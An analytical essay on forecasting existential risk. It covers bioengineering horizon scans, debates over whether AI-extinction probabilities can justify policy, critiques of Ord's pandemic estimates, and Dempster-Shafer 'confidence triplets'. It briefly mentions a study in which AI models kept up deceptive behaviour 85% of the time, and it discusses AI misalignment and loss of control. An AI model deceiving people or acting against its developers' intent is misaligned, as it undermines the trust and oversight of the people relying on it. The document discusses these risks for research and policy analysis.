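| Within 5 years | Fuel from artificial photosynthesis; crops with better photosynthesis; new gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild populations); human genome editing; military research | Outsourced "cloud" laboratories; crops for changing climates; protein design; philanthropy's influence on research; regulation of DNA databases |
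| In 5–10 years | 3D-printed body parts; microbiome therapies; vaccines from plants; illegal drugs from engineered organisms; genetic firewalls; automated design tools; biology as an information science; security of automated laboratories; the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources; espionage and biocrime | Gene drives in farming; neuron-like probes; distributed drug manufacturing; engineered viruses that kill bacteria; genomics combined with computing; engineered microbiomes in farming; plants that clean soil; edible vaccines; personalised medicine |
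| After 10 years | New drug makers; platform technologies for pandemics; outdated lists of dangerous organisms; new ownership models; protection of infrastructure | Bio-based materials; plants that emit chemical signals; malicious neurochemistry; carbon capture by engineered organisms; pig organs for transplant; governance of cognitive enhancement |

Few of these issues could plausibly lead to the death of a tenth of humanity, partly because Wintle and colleagues dropped some issues that bioengineers already discussed widely. These included one of the worst dangers, the extreme risk from small malicious groups. They stress that the final 20 are not necessarily the most important issues, so the list is not a ranking of dangers.

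The lists also depend a lot on who took part. In the first round of the 2017 scan, the median rank correlation between pairs of participants was 0.11, where 1 means they ranked the issues identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.15. This agreement was weak, though certainly more than chance would produce, and Wintle and colleagues call it substantial.

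The second scan raises a similar doubt. Eleven of its final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 after the first round, which Kemp and colleagues take as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It may well have, but 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, so the second round also had different voters. The final issues also weren't very new, since on average 69% of participants had already heard of each one.

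### What became of the issues

Some issues identified in the 2017 scan soon became important. He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. Researchers reported that engineered plants produced about 20% more biomass in the field. Kemp and colleagues also note that many COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms developed for other diseases. The scan had included such platforms among issues more than ten years away, but they became important within three.

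Protein design was in the nearest-term group on the 2020 list, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three researchers for protein design and structure prediction. Kemp and colleagues had warned that the same methods could produce more lethal agents or make toxins easier to manufacture.

These are selected successes, and a fair test would also count the failures. When reviewers asked which of the 2017 issues had come into effect, Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive answer would need a separate method and article. They planned to repeat the scan every three years and suggested pairing the updates with reviews of accuracy.

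Such a review should also cover what the scans left out. Wintle and colleagues, for example, left xenobiology, the engineering of life with an unnatural biochemistry, off their list as too improbable, difficult or distant. In late 2024 a group of scientists warned that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade immune defences, and urged other scientists not to create them. Wintle and colleagues had recognised that remote possibilities can be worth scanning for, and suggested a separate process for them.

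### Who chooses the methods and values

Luke Kemp, who led the second scan, has also argued that the whole field represents too few people. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, conclude that existing approaches to existential risk are "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. Their main target is what they call the techno-utopian approach. It defines existential risk by the loss of an enormous amount of future value, and it relies on three sets of ideas:

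- Utilitarianism judges actions by the total well-being they produce.
- Transhumanism favours using technology to transform human beings.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

On such a definition, a comfortable society that never developed much further could count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue that most people do not hold these values, and that a field which speaks for humanity should not build them into its definitions. They add that the approach suits elites who contribute to the risk. They also worry about securitisation, in which governments treat a problem as an emergency that justifies exceptional powers.

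Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how extinction or global catastrophe could happen from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. They also want the field to be more diverse and its policy recommendations to be more democratic.

Almost every moral outlook condemns the death of billions of people, so nobody needs to be a longtermist to want safer laboratories. But priorities can reverse when the threshold for a catastrophe changes. Whoever chooses the threshold may therefore also choose the priority, and Cremer and Kemp have a good case for asking who that should be.

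A defender of the existing approach could also point out that future generations cannot vote, so a democratic process among people alive today might neglect them. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues list them among the groups that cannot demand justice for themselves. A vote also cannot establish how easily a virus spreads. Wider participation seems most useful for deciding which outcomes matter and who should bear the burden of preventing them, though it may also bring in facts that a narrow group would miss. The 2020 scan had more varied participants than the first and produced a noticeably different list, but its organisers had also broadened the definition of bioengineering and the science had advanced, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the change in participants.

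### Whether a map can set priorities

The classification's broad groups alone give 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations of system, spread and failure, and each could contain many scenarios. Avin and colleagues hope that exploring the neglected combinations will reveal unknown dangers, though they accept that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. A research group could not study every combination in depth, so it needs some idea of which are likely to choose among them.

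Participants in the scans gave each issue a single score, so a high score could mean a probable development with moderate effects or an improbable one with enormous effects. Kemp and colleagues considered separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, as well as estimates of uncertainty. They decided that separate scores would burden participants for little benefit, and that experts judge their own uncertainty badly. A single score may be reasonable for listing topics to investigate, but it hides the distinction between likelihood and impact, which matters most for extreme risks.

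Beard and colleagues, from the same Cambridge centre, accept much of the systemic view. They agree that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a wider collapse and a failure to respond, and they recommend using the Delphi method more widely. But they still want numerical estimates for setting priorities, within an assessment that combines scenarios and accounts for the resilience of global systems.

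Avin and colleagues concede part of this in their 2018 paper, writing that a measure that helps against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter. Suppose a food programme would save the same number of lives after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war, and a vaccine programme with the same cost would save that number in a pandemic. If the pandemic is ten times as likely as the other three disasters combined, the vaccine programme is the better investment, even though it helps in only one of the four.

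## The case against basing policy on such probabilities

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can give an estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI that a government should act on. The essay appeared in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, which they have since renamed AI as Normal Technology. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separately objects that well-known estimates of existential risk are too high and are backed by too little argument.

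People who criticize these probabilities may mean that they are wrong, that they are uninformative, or that a government has no right to restrict anyone because of them. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. An estimate can be right by luck and still be uninformative. A government may also have no right to act on a correct estimate, just as a court may throw out a true confession because of how the police obtained it.

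Narayanan and Kapoor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A policymaker who restricts AI because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.
3. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events (induction), by calculating from a trusted model (deduction), or by pointing to a record of good judgement.
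4. None of these works for AI extinction.
5. Governments should therefore not base policy on forecasts of it.

### The missing reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to forecast. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that no country had left the euro by 2015, but someone forecasting a Greek exit could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

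Forecasters have tried comparing human extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but object that none of these cases bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it.

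Even a long record of past events may not make such estimates much more reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Their death tolls follow a regular pattern, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure very seriously because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight downward curve in the extended line could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

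A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many of the most important risks lack a clear reference class and that forecasts of them are still useful. She cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. On 15 December 2021, when about 100 people had answered, the Metaculus forecast was a 34% chance of an invasion before 2023. It stood at 45% on 28 January and rose to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

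The forecasters beat some of the commentators, but they had precedents to draw on. States have invaded their neighbours many times, and Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014. The example is a good argument for forecasting wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute.

A commenter on AI Snake Oil suggested encounters between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a closer reference class. The commenter added that forecasters would first have to predict when AI will become smarter than people and when it will be separate from them. Using this reference class therefore leaves much the same unknowns as before.

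### The missing theory

Forecasters can estimate the risk of a catastrophe without past ones to count, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

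Similar attempts for AI have mostly estimated when human-level AI will arrive. Several works assume that such a system would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then make further assumptions about how many that is. Narayanan and Kapoor think these assumptions are far weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, they would give no information about the chance of losing control of AI.

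Another reader at AI Snake Oil replied that a model made entirely of guesses can still be useful, because its builder has to write down every assumption and can then test which ones affect the answer most. The Metaculus employee uses two imaginary people to make a related case for numbers. One, a sceptic, puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the other puts it at 10%. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and she would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened.

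The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an event that would justify an estimate of one in a thousand, then the risk today is at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. That is ten times what she claims to believe. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had only said "very unlikely", which is a reason to use numbers. But beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong.

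### Testing the forecasters

Forecasters who cannot explain a probability estimate might ask people to trust their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is very good at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should change their mind about aliens as a result, because skill at predicting elections is weak evidence about aliens.

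They also argue that ordinary scoring cannot detect people who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they consider, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports any probability below 1% as 1%, even if it is one in a million.

Two common ways to score forecasts are the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, and the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G with the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score.

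G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events that fall below the floor. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε (logarithmic) or ε² (Brier), so over all events it is about ε² or ε³. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so after *N* forecasts the noise in the average is about √(0.1/*N*). For the noise to be smaller than the advantage, *N* has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which is 10⁸ or 10¹².

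These enormous numbers apply only if F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, they get identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores is then only about ε² or ε⁴, so *N* grows like 1/ε². About 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would affect the comparison.

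Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". A forecasting site could look for it by asking many questions about unlikely events. But a good score on ordinary unlikely events would not show that someone can judge the risk of AI extinction, so the objection about aliens still applies.

Estimates of these probabilities vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy, gave 0.38%.

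The wording of a question can make a far bigger difference. As titotal recounts, the institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median answer was 2% when it asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, it mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, so the public's figures seem to reflect the question's wording more than the risk from AI. This survey doesn't show that the figures from the tournament's participants, who had months to think and argue, are equally uninformative.

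### Thorstad on biological risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are inflated, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair way to decide who must justify a law, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high.

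*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) challenges particular estimates by examining the chapter on pandemics in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones.

Ord gives good reasons for optimism about natural pandemics. The fossil record suggests that the extinction risk from natural causes is below 0.1% a century, and Europe recovered from the Black Death. He concludes that most of the remaining risk comes from a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Thorstad can find no argument for putting that risk at 1 in 10,000. He adds that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that he should instead consider 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier than COVID-19. That seems correct,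 but someone would still have to estimate how many would be deadly enough.

Ord's case on engineered pandemics draws on laboratory research, state weapons programmes and terrorism:

- Laboratory research: Ord describes an experiment in which Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 influenza between ferrets until it could spread between mammals, and he lists escapes from laboratories. Thorstad accepts these facts, but says they point to a pandemic like that of 1918, which was not an existential catastrophe. The largest death toll modelled in a thousand-page report for the US government on such research was 80 million.
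- Weapons programmes: The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists to turn diseases into weapons. Thorstad says Ord leaves out how little they achieved, and quotes an expert who concluded that they never had a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.
- Terrorism: Ord asks what will happen when groups like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 22 people with nerve agents, are able to start a pandemic. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument, and that Ord needs to show such groups will get the means. He also denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

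The Soviet example is weaker than Thorstad suggests, because a disease that spreads out of control is a poor battlefield weapon but is the kind Ord fears. Another comment on Thorstad's post pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100. Amateur biologists may be able to do far more in 2085 than they can now, and there cannot yet be empirical evidence of what they will do.

Critics have also questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. An earlier part of his series draws its account of expert opinion from a few sources, including a group at King's College and a panel convened by a member of that group.

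A newer survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists about a much smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance each year, which implies about a 20% chance of at least one by 2100. For Ord's figure to be right, roughly one in six such epidemics would have to become an existential catastrophe, which looks high. But the specialists raised their estimate to 1.5% a year if AI models gain certain abilities, and at that rate the required share would be about one in thirty.

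Thorstad says he has struggled to get people in effective altruism, the movement Ord belongs to, to tell him exactly what the threat is. Some may be keeping quiet because a detailed description could help an attacker. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that appealing to this danger shuts down discussion, since nobody can explain the reasons for the appeal. Ord's supporters may therefore have better arguments than those in print, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

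Thorstad's criticism shows that Ord's published case does not justify a figure as high as 1 in 30, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong, which would take good evidence for a lower one. He describes the leading estimates, which run from 1% to 3.3%, as only "a bit too high". He is writing about existential catastrophe, so his doubts give little reason to dismiss the risk of a pandemic that kills tens of millions.

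### What a government owes the people it restricts

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science" as an example of politicians rejecting rules against harms that nobody has yet observed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a question of legitimacy, which is whether the people a rule burdens could accept the reason for it. This is different from demanding observed harm. A ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would burden companies and researchers who benefit from them. If the reason for the ban is a 3% chance of extinction, and the forecaster cannot explain why it isn't 0.003%, those people have a fair complaint.

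This complaint rests on the moral principle about freedom and on the claim that reasonable people can reject the 3% figure, which they can if it is uninformative. The figure could still be correct. The complaint also applies only to coercion. A funder who turns down the influenza experiment forces nobody to do anything, so the funder can use a rough probability without violating the principle. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not object to forecasts in academic work or private decisions. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument also does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

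But the people exposed to a danger are owed a justification too. If a laboratory's experiment might start a pandemic, the people who would catch the disease never agreed to the risk. A government that allows the experiment cannot justify this to them by saying that nobody knows how likely an escape is. One reader at AI Snake Oil imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have data for estimating the danger, but people would expect their government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better.

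The spaceship example shows that a government can sometimes justify a restriction without a reliable probability, and that doing nothing also needs a defence. It doesn't justify a ban on open models, because people still disagree about whether uncontrollable AI is possible, whereas everyone could see the spaceship.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they called unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They wanted governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They considered forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects useful because these can soon be checked against events.

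Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should help whether the risk is high or low. This is a sound reply to the confident part of the essay's conclusion, but it doesn't refute the essay's criticism of the forecasts, which Englander largely accepts.

They restated the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the matter. The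 comparison is odd because astronomers could put a well-founded number on that risk while it was still speculative.

The 2025 essay also assumes that AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow the same patterns. For example, it expects organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that dangerous systems fail early. But this uses past technologies as a reference class, and nine months earlier the same authors had argued that AI extinction has no reference class. They could reply that they are predicting how people will adopt AI, for which there are precedents. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies.

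By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had become more willing to consider restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that precaution is sometimes warranted and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They still prefer to strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. They haven't withdrawn the 2024 argument and still list it among their foundational essays in *At a glance*.

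Narayanan and Kapoor most need the kind of judgement they distrust when deciding whether to support open models. In 2025 they wrote that releasing models openly would help society if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommended cautious support for open releases anyway. By their own standard, a good policy should at least do no harm if its main assumptions turn out to be false, and supporting open releases might do harm in that case. It makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits to outweigh the danger, and they can't demonstrate this any better than the forecasters can demonstrate their estimate of 3%.

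## The case for stating ignorance separately from likelihood

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep probabilities of human extinction from AI out of policy because so little is known. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that little is known but wants experts to report how little they know. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. He wants policymakers to keep asking for one, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

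### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn uses the example of a die to separate three questions that people tend to confuse. Someone is about to roll a six-sided die and has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

You have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour of a claim. You have also seen two sides without a star, so at most four have one. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a claim from 1, so here it is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

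Belief in this sense is narrower than a degree of belief. Someone whose degree of belief in a star is 1/3 must have a degree of belief of 2/3 in no star. Belief here is 1/6 for a star and 2/6 for no star, and the remaining 3/6 supports neither. If you turned the die over and found only one more star, Belief, Plausibility and probability for a star would all become 2/6.

The two measures come from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn thinks they suit AI because most of what matters there is unknown. He cites a study in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. The study measured a frequency, but experts still do not know when a model in real use would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

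### Confidence triplets

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other measures follow from it:

- Belief = *C*
- Plausibility = *C* + *I*
- Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Very different triplets can give the same probability.

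| Triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert who gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know the odds, so a policymaker who trusts her should take the probability to be 25% and not expect further research to change it. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] admits to knowing almost nothing. His estimate is also 25%, but it rests on so little evidence that a tiny shift to [0.002, 0.002, 0.996] would double it to 50%. The policymaker should expect his estimate to change a lot as evidence comes in, and might reasonably fund research before doing anything expensive.

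Lohn's probability formula is less well justified than the contrast it illustrates. It leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the existing evidence. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives the die a 5/12 chance of a star instead of 1/3, and gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] a probability of almost 50% instead of 25%. The formula also gives a probability of 100% for [0.25, 0, 0.75], which describes someone with modest evidence for a catastrophe and none against it.

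Triplets might show where a disagreement lies. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. The worried group's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much remains unknown. These triplets fit the two estimates, but Lohn thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, judging by the reasons they gave. The study can't confirm this because nobody asked the groups the extra questions needed for a triplet.

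### Combining two experts

An analyst who does not fully trust an expert can discount the expert's triplet. Suppose the triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies *C* and *N* by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and Plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76. The probability is still 0.2, so a policymaker who sees only that number cannot tell that the analyst has doubts.

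Discounting an unreliable source shifts weight from its claim to ignorance, not to the opposite claim, because the source may still be right. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to a degree of 0.8, but the other 0.2 is not evidence that he is innocent.

Lohn's appendix then combines the estimates of two invented experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both claim to know the odds exactly, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. The contradictory pairs, which Lohn calls the conflict, add up to 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, giving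 [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

"Conflict" has a technical meaning here. Two experts who both answer 50% and claim no ignorance have a conflict of 0.5, even though they agree.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst interprets the 85% and 80% that the experts did not assign to catastrophe.

| Interpretation of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
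| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, with both experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, with both experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn takes this as a reason to ask experts what they mean instead of guessing. It also means that if an analyst applied these rules to published probabilities, which come without triplets, the results would mostly reflect the analyst's own assumptions.

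Yager's rule, like Dempster's, requires independent evidence, but people who study AI risk tend to read the same papers. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, the analyst takes the square root of each number, multiplies the matching parts and rescales the results to sum to one. For A and B at 30% reliability, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their individual views.

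### Strong disagreement

Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when sources contradict each other almost completely. Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can have paradoxical results and cites *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence and Its Implication* (1986) by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives a version of Zadeh's best-known example, in which two doctors disagree about a patient. One assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the other 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, which makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT*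 (2009) points out that the result would be the same however little weight they gave the tumour, as long as it was more than zero.

Something similar can happen with only two outcomes. If one expert's triplet is [0.99, 0.01, 0] and the other's is [0, 1, 0], Dempster's rule combines them into certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The result would be the same however many experts shared the first one's view. If the second expert's triplet were [0.01, 0.99, 0], the result would be an even chance of catastrophe with no ignorance, even though the experts contradict each other.

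One defence of Dempster's rule is that the inputs are at fault, because no doctor should rule out a colleague's diagnosis completely. If the analyst discounts each doctor's opinion by treating it as 90% reliable, the rule gives about 0.41 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.13 to a tumour and 0.05 to ignorance, which is quite sensible. *DSmT* objects that an earlier defender of the rule, Rolf Haenni, solved only a modified version of the example. Discounting also modifies the example, but real experts are never perfectly reliable, so an analyst would face the modified version. The analyst still has to choose how reliable to assume each doctor is.

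Analysts could also refuse to use the rule when the conflict is too high, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the limit. With a limit of 0.70, they would accept a result when the conflict is 0.6999 and reject it when the conflict is 0.7001. Philippe Smets proposed allowing for answers that are not on the list and no longer rescaling, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes. This works for the doctors, because the patient may have some other illness, but not for a catastrophe, which either happens or does not.

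In the doctors' case, Yager's rule avoids the false certainty by assigning 0.99 to ignorance. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) describes both Dempster's rule and Yager's as unreliable under high conflict and proposes another. Critics of Dempster's rule often have a replacement to promote, and an analyst can get a different answer by switching between these replacements.

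### Aven and the IPCC

Triplets are also as subjective as the probabilities they supplement. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, point out that an analyst who cannot settle on one number will hardly find it easier to settle on upper and lower bounds. They also doubt that Belief has a clear enough meaning. A probability of 0.25 expresses the same uncertainty as drawing a red ball from an urn where a quarter of the balls are red. Shafer's equivalent for a Belief of 0.25 is testimony from a witness with a 25% chance of being reliable. This comparison is harder to picture when the evidence is a chain of arguments about future machines.

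Flage and Aven share Lohn's worry that a probability can hide ignorance. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, is Lohn's main authority for it. Aven (2010), in *On how to define, understand and describe risk*, argues that uncertainty should replace probability in the definition of risk. In *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016) he writes the definition as (*A*, *C*, *U*). On an oil platform, *A* is the events that might happen, such as a gas leak, *C* is their consequences for the workers, and *U* is the uncertainty about both. (His *C* has nothing to do with the *C* in Lohn's triplets.)

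An assessor then describes the risk with another triplet, (*C′*, *Q*, *K*). *C′* is the consequence she chooses to study, such as the number of deaths, *Q* is a measure of uncertainty, and *K* is the knowledge behind both, including its strength. *Q* is usually a probability, so Aven removes probability from the definition of risk but keeps it as a tool for describing risk. Lohn quotes his complaint that some perspectives on risk are "simply misguiding the decision-maker". Aven's best example is using expected loss as a general concept of risk. A certain loss of eight million lives a year and a one in a thousand yearly chance of human extinction have the same expected toll, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. Aven also applies the complaint to definitions that rely purely on probability, so Lohn quotes him fairly, but Aven prefers a different remedy.

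When knowledge is poor, Flage and colleagues recommend keeping an exact probability and describing the knowledge behind it in words. They call that knowledge weak if any of these is true:

- the assumptions are strong simplifications;
- data are missing or unreliable;
- experts disagree;
- nobody understands the phenomena well, or the models predict badly.

Knowledge counts as strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate. Estimates of AI catastrophe seem to meet none of these conditions, and estimates of extinction from engineered pandemics would not do much better. Because both would get the label "weak", the label warns a funder about the estimates but doesn't help her compare them.

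An analyst learns more by testing her assumptions one at a time. If she has assumed that gas leaking from a process plant ignites at once, she can recalculate the expected deaths for ignition after 30 seconds. If the number changes a lot and she has little evidence for immediate ignition, that assumption needs more research.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports likelihood and confidence separately. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Beard and colleagues think people who study existential risk often overstate their confidence, and recommend that they adopt this practice. An astronomer could then say with high confidence that a huge asteroid impact this century is extremely unlikely,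 while an AI researcher might say with low confidence that an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

The IPCC's approach needs no combination rule, and readers can consider the evidence and the agreement separately. But "low confidence" does not show how far the estimate might move, or in which direction. Lohn's triplet is meant to show both, though someone has to make up the numbers.

### Decisions that need a single number

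A funder who has to approve or reject the influenza experiment may find a triplet unhelpful, because she cannot calculate a single expected death toll from a Belief of 0.06 and a Plausibility of 0.76 that the virus will escape. Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, hold that probability is all anyone needs and that difficulty in choosing a number is a problem with how people make the judgement. Flage and colleagues accept that probability alone can work when the person assessing the risk also makes the decision, because she brings her own judgement to both. But a minister who receives the number from an analyst does not know how much evidence supports it. This is a good reason to tell the minister how little is known, but not a reason to prefer a triplet to a paragraph of plain English.

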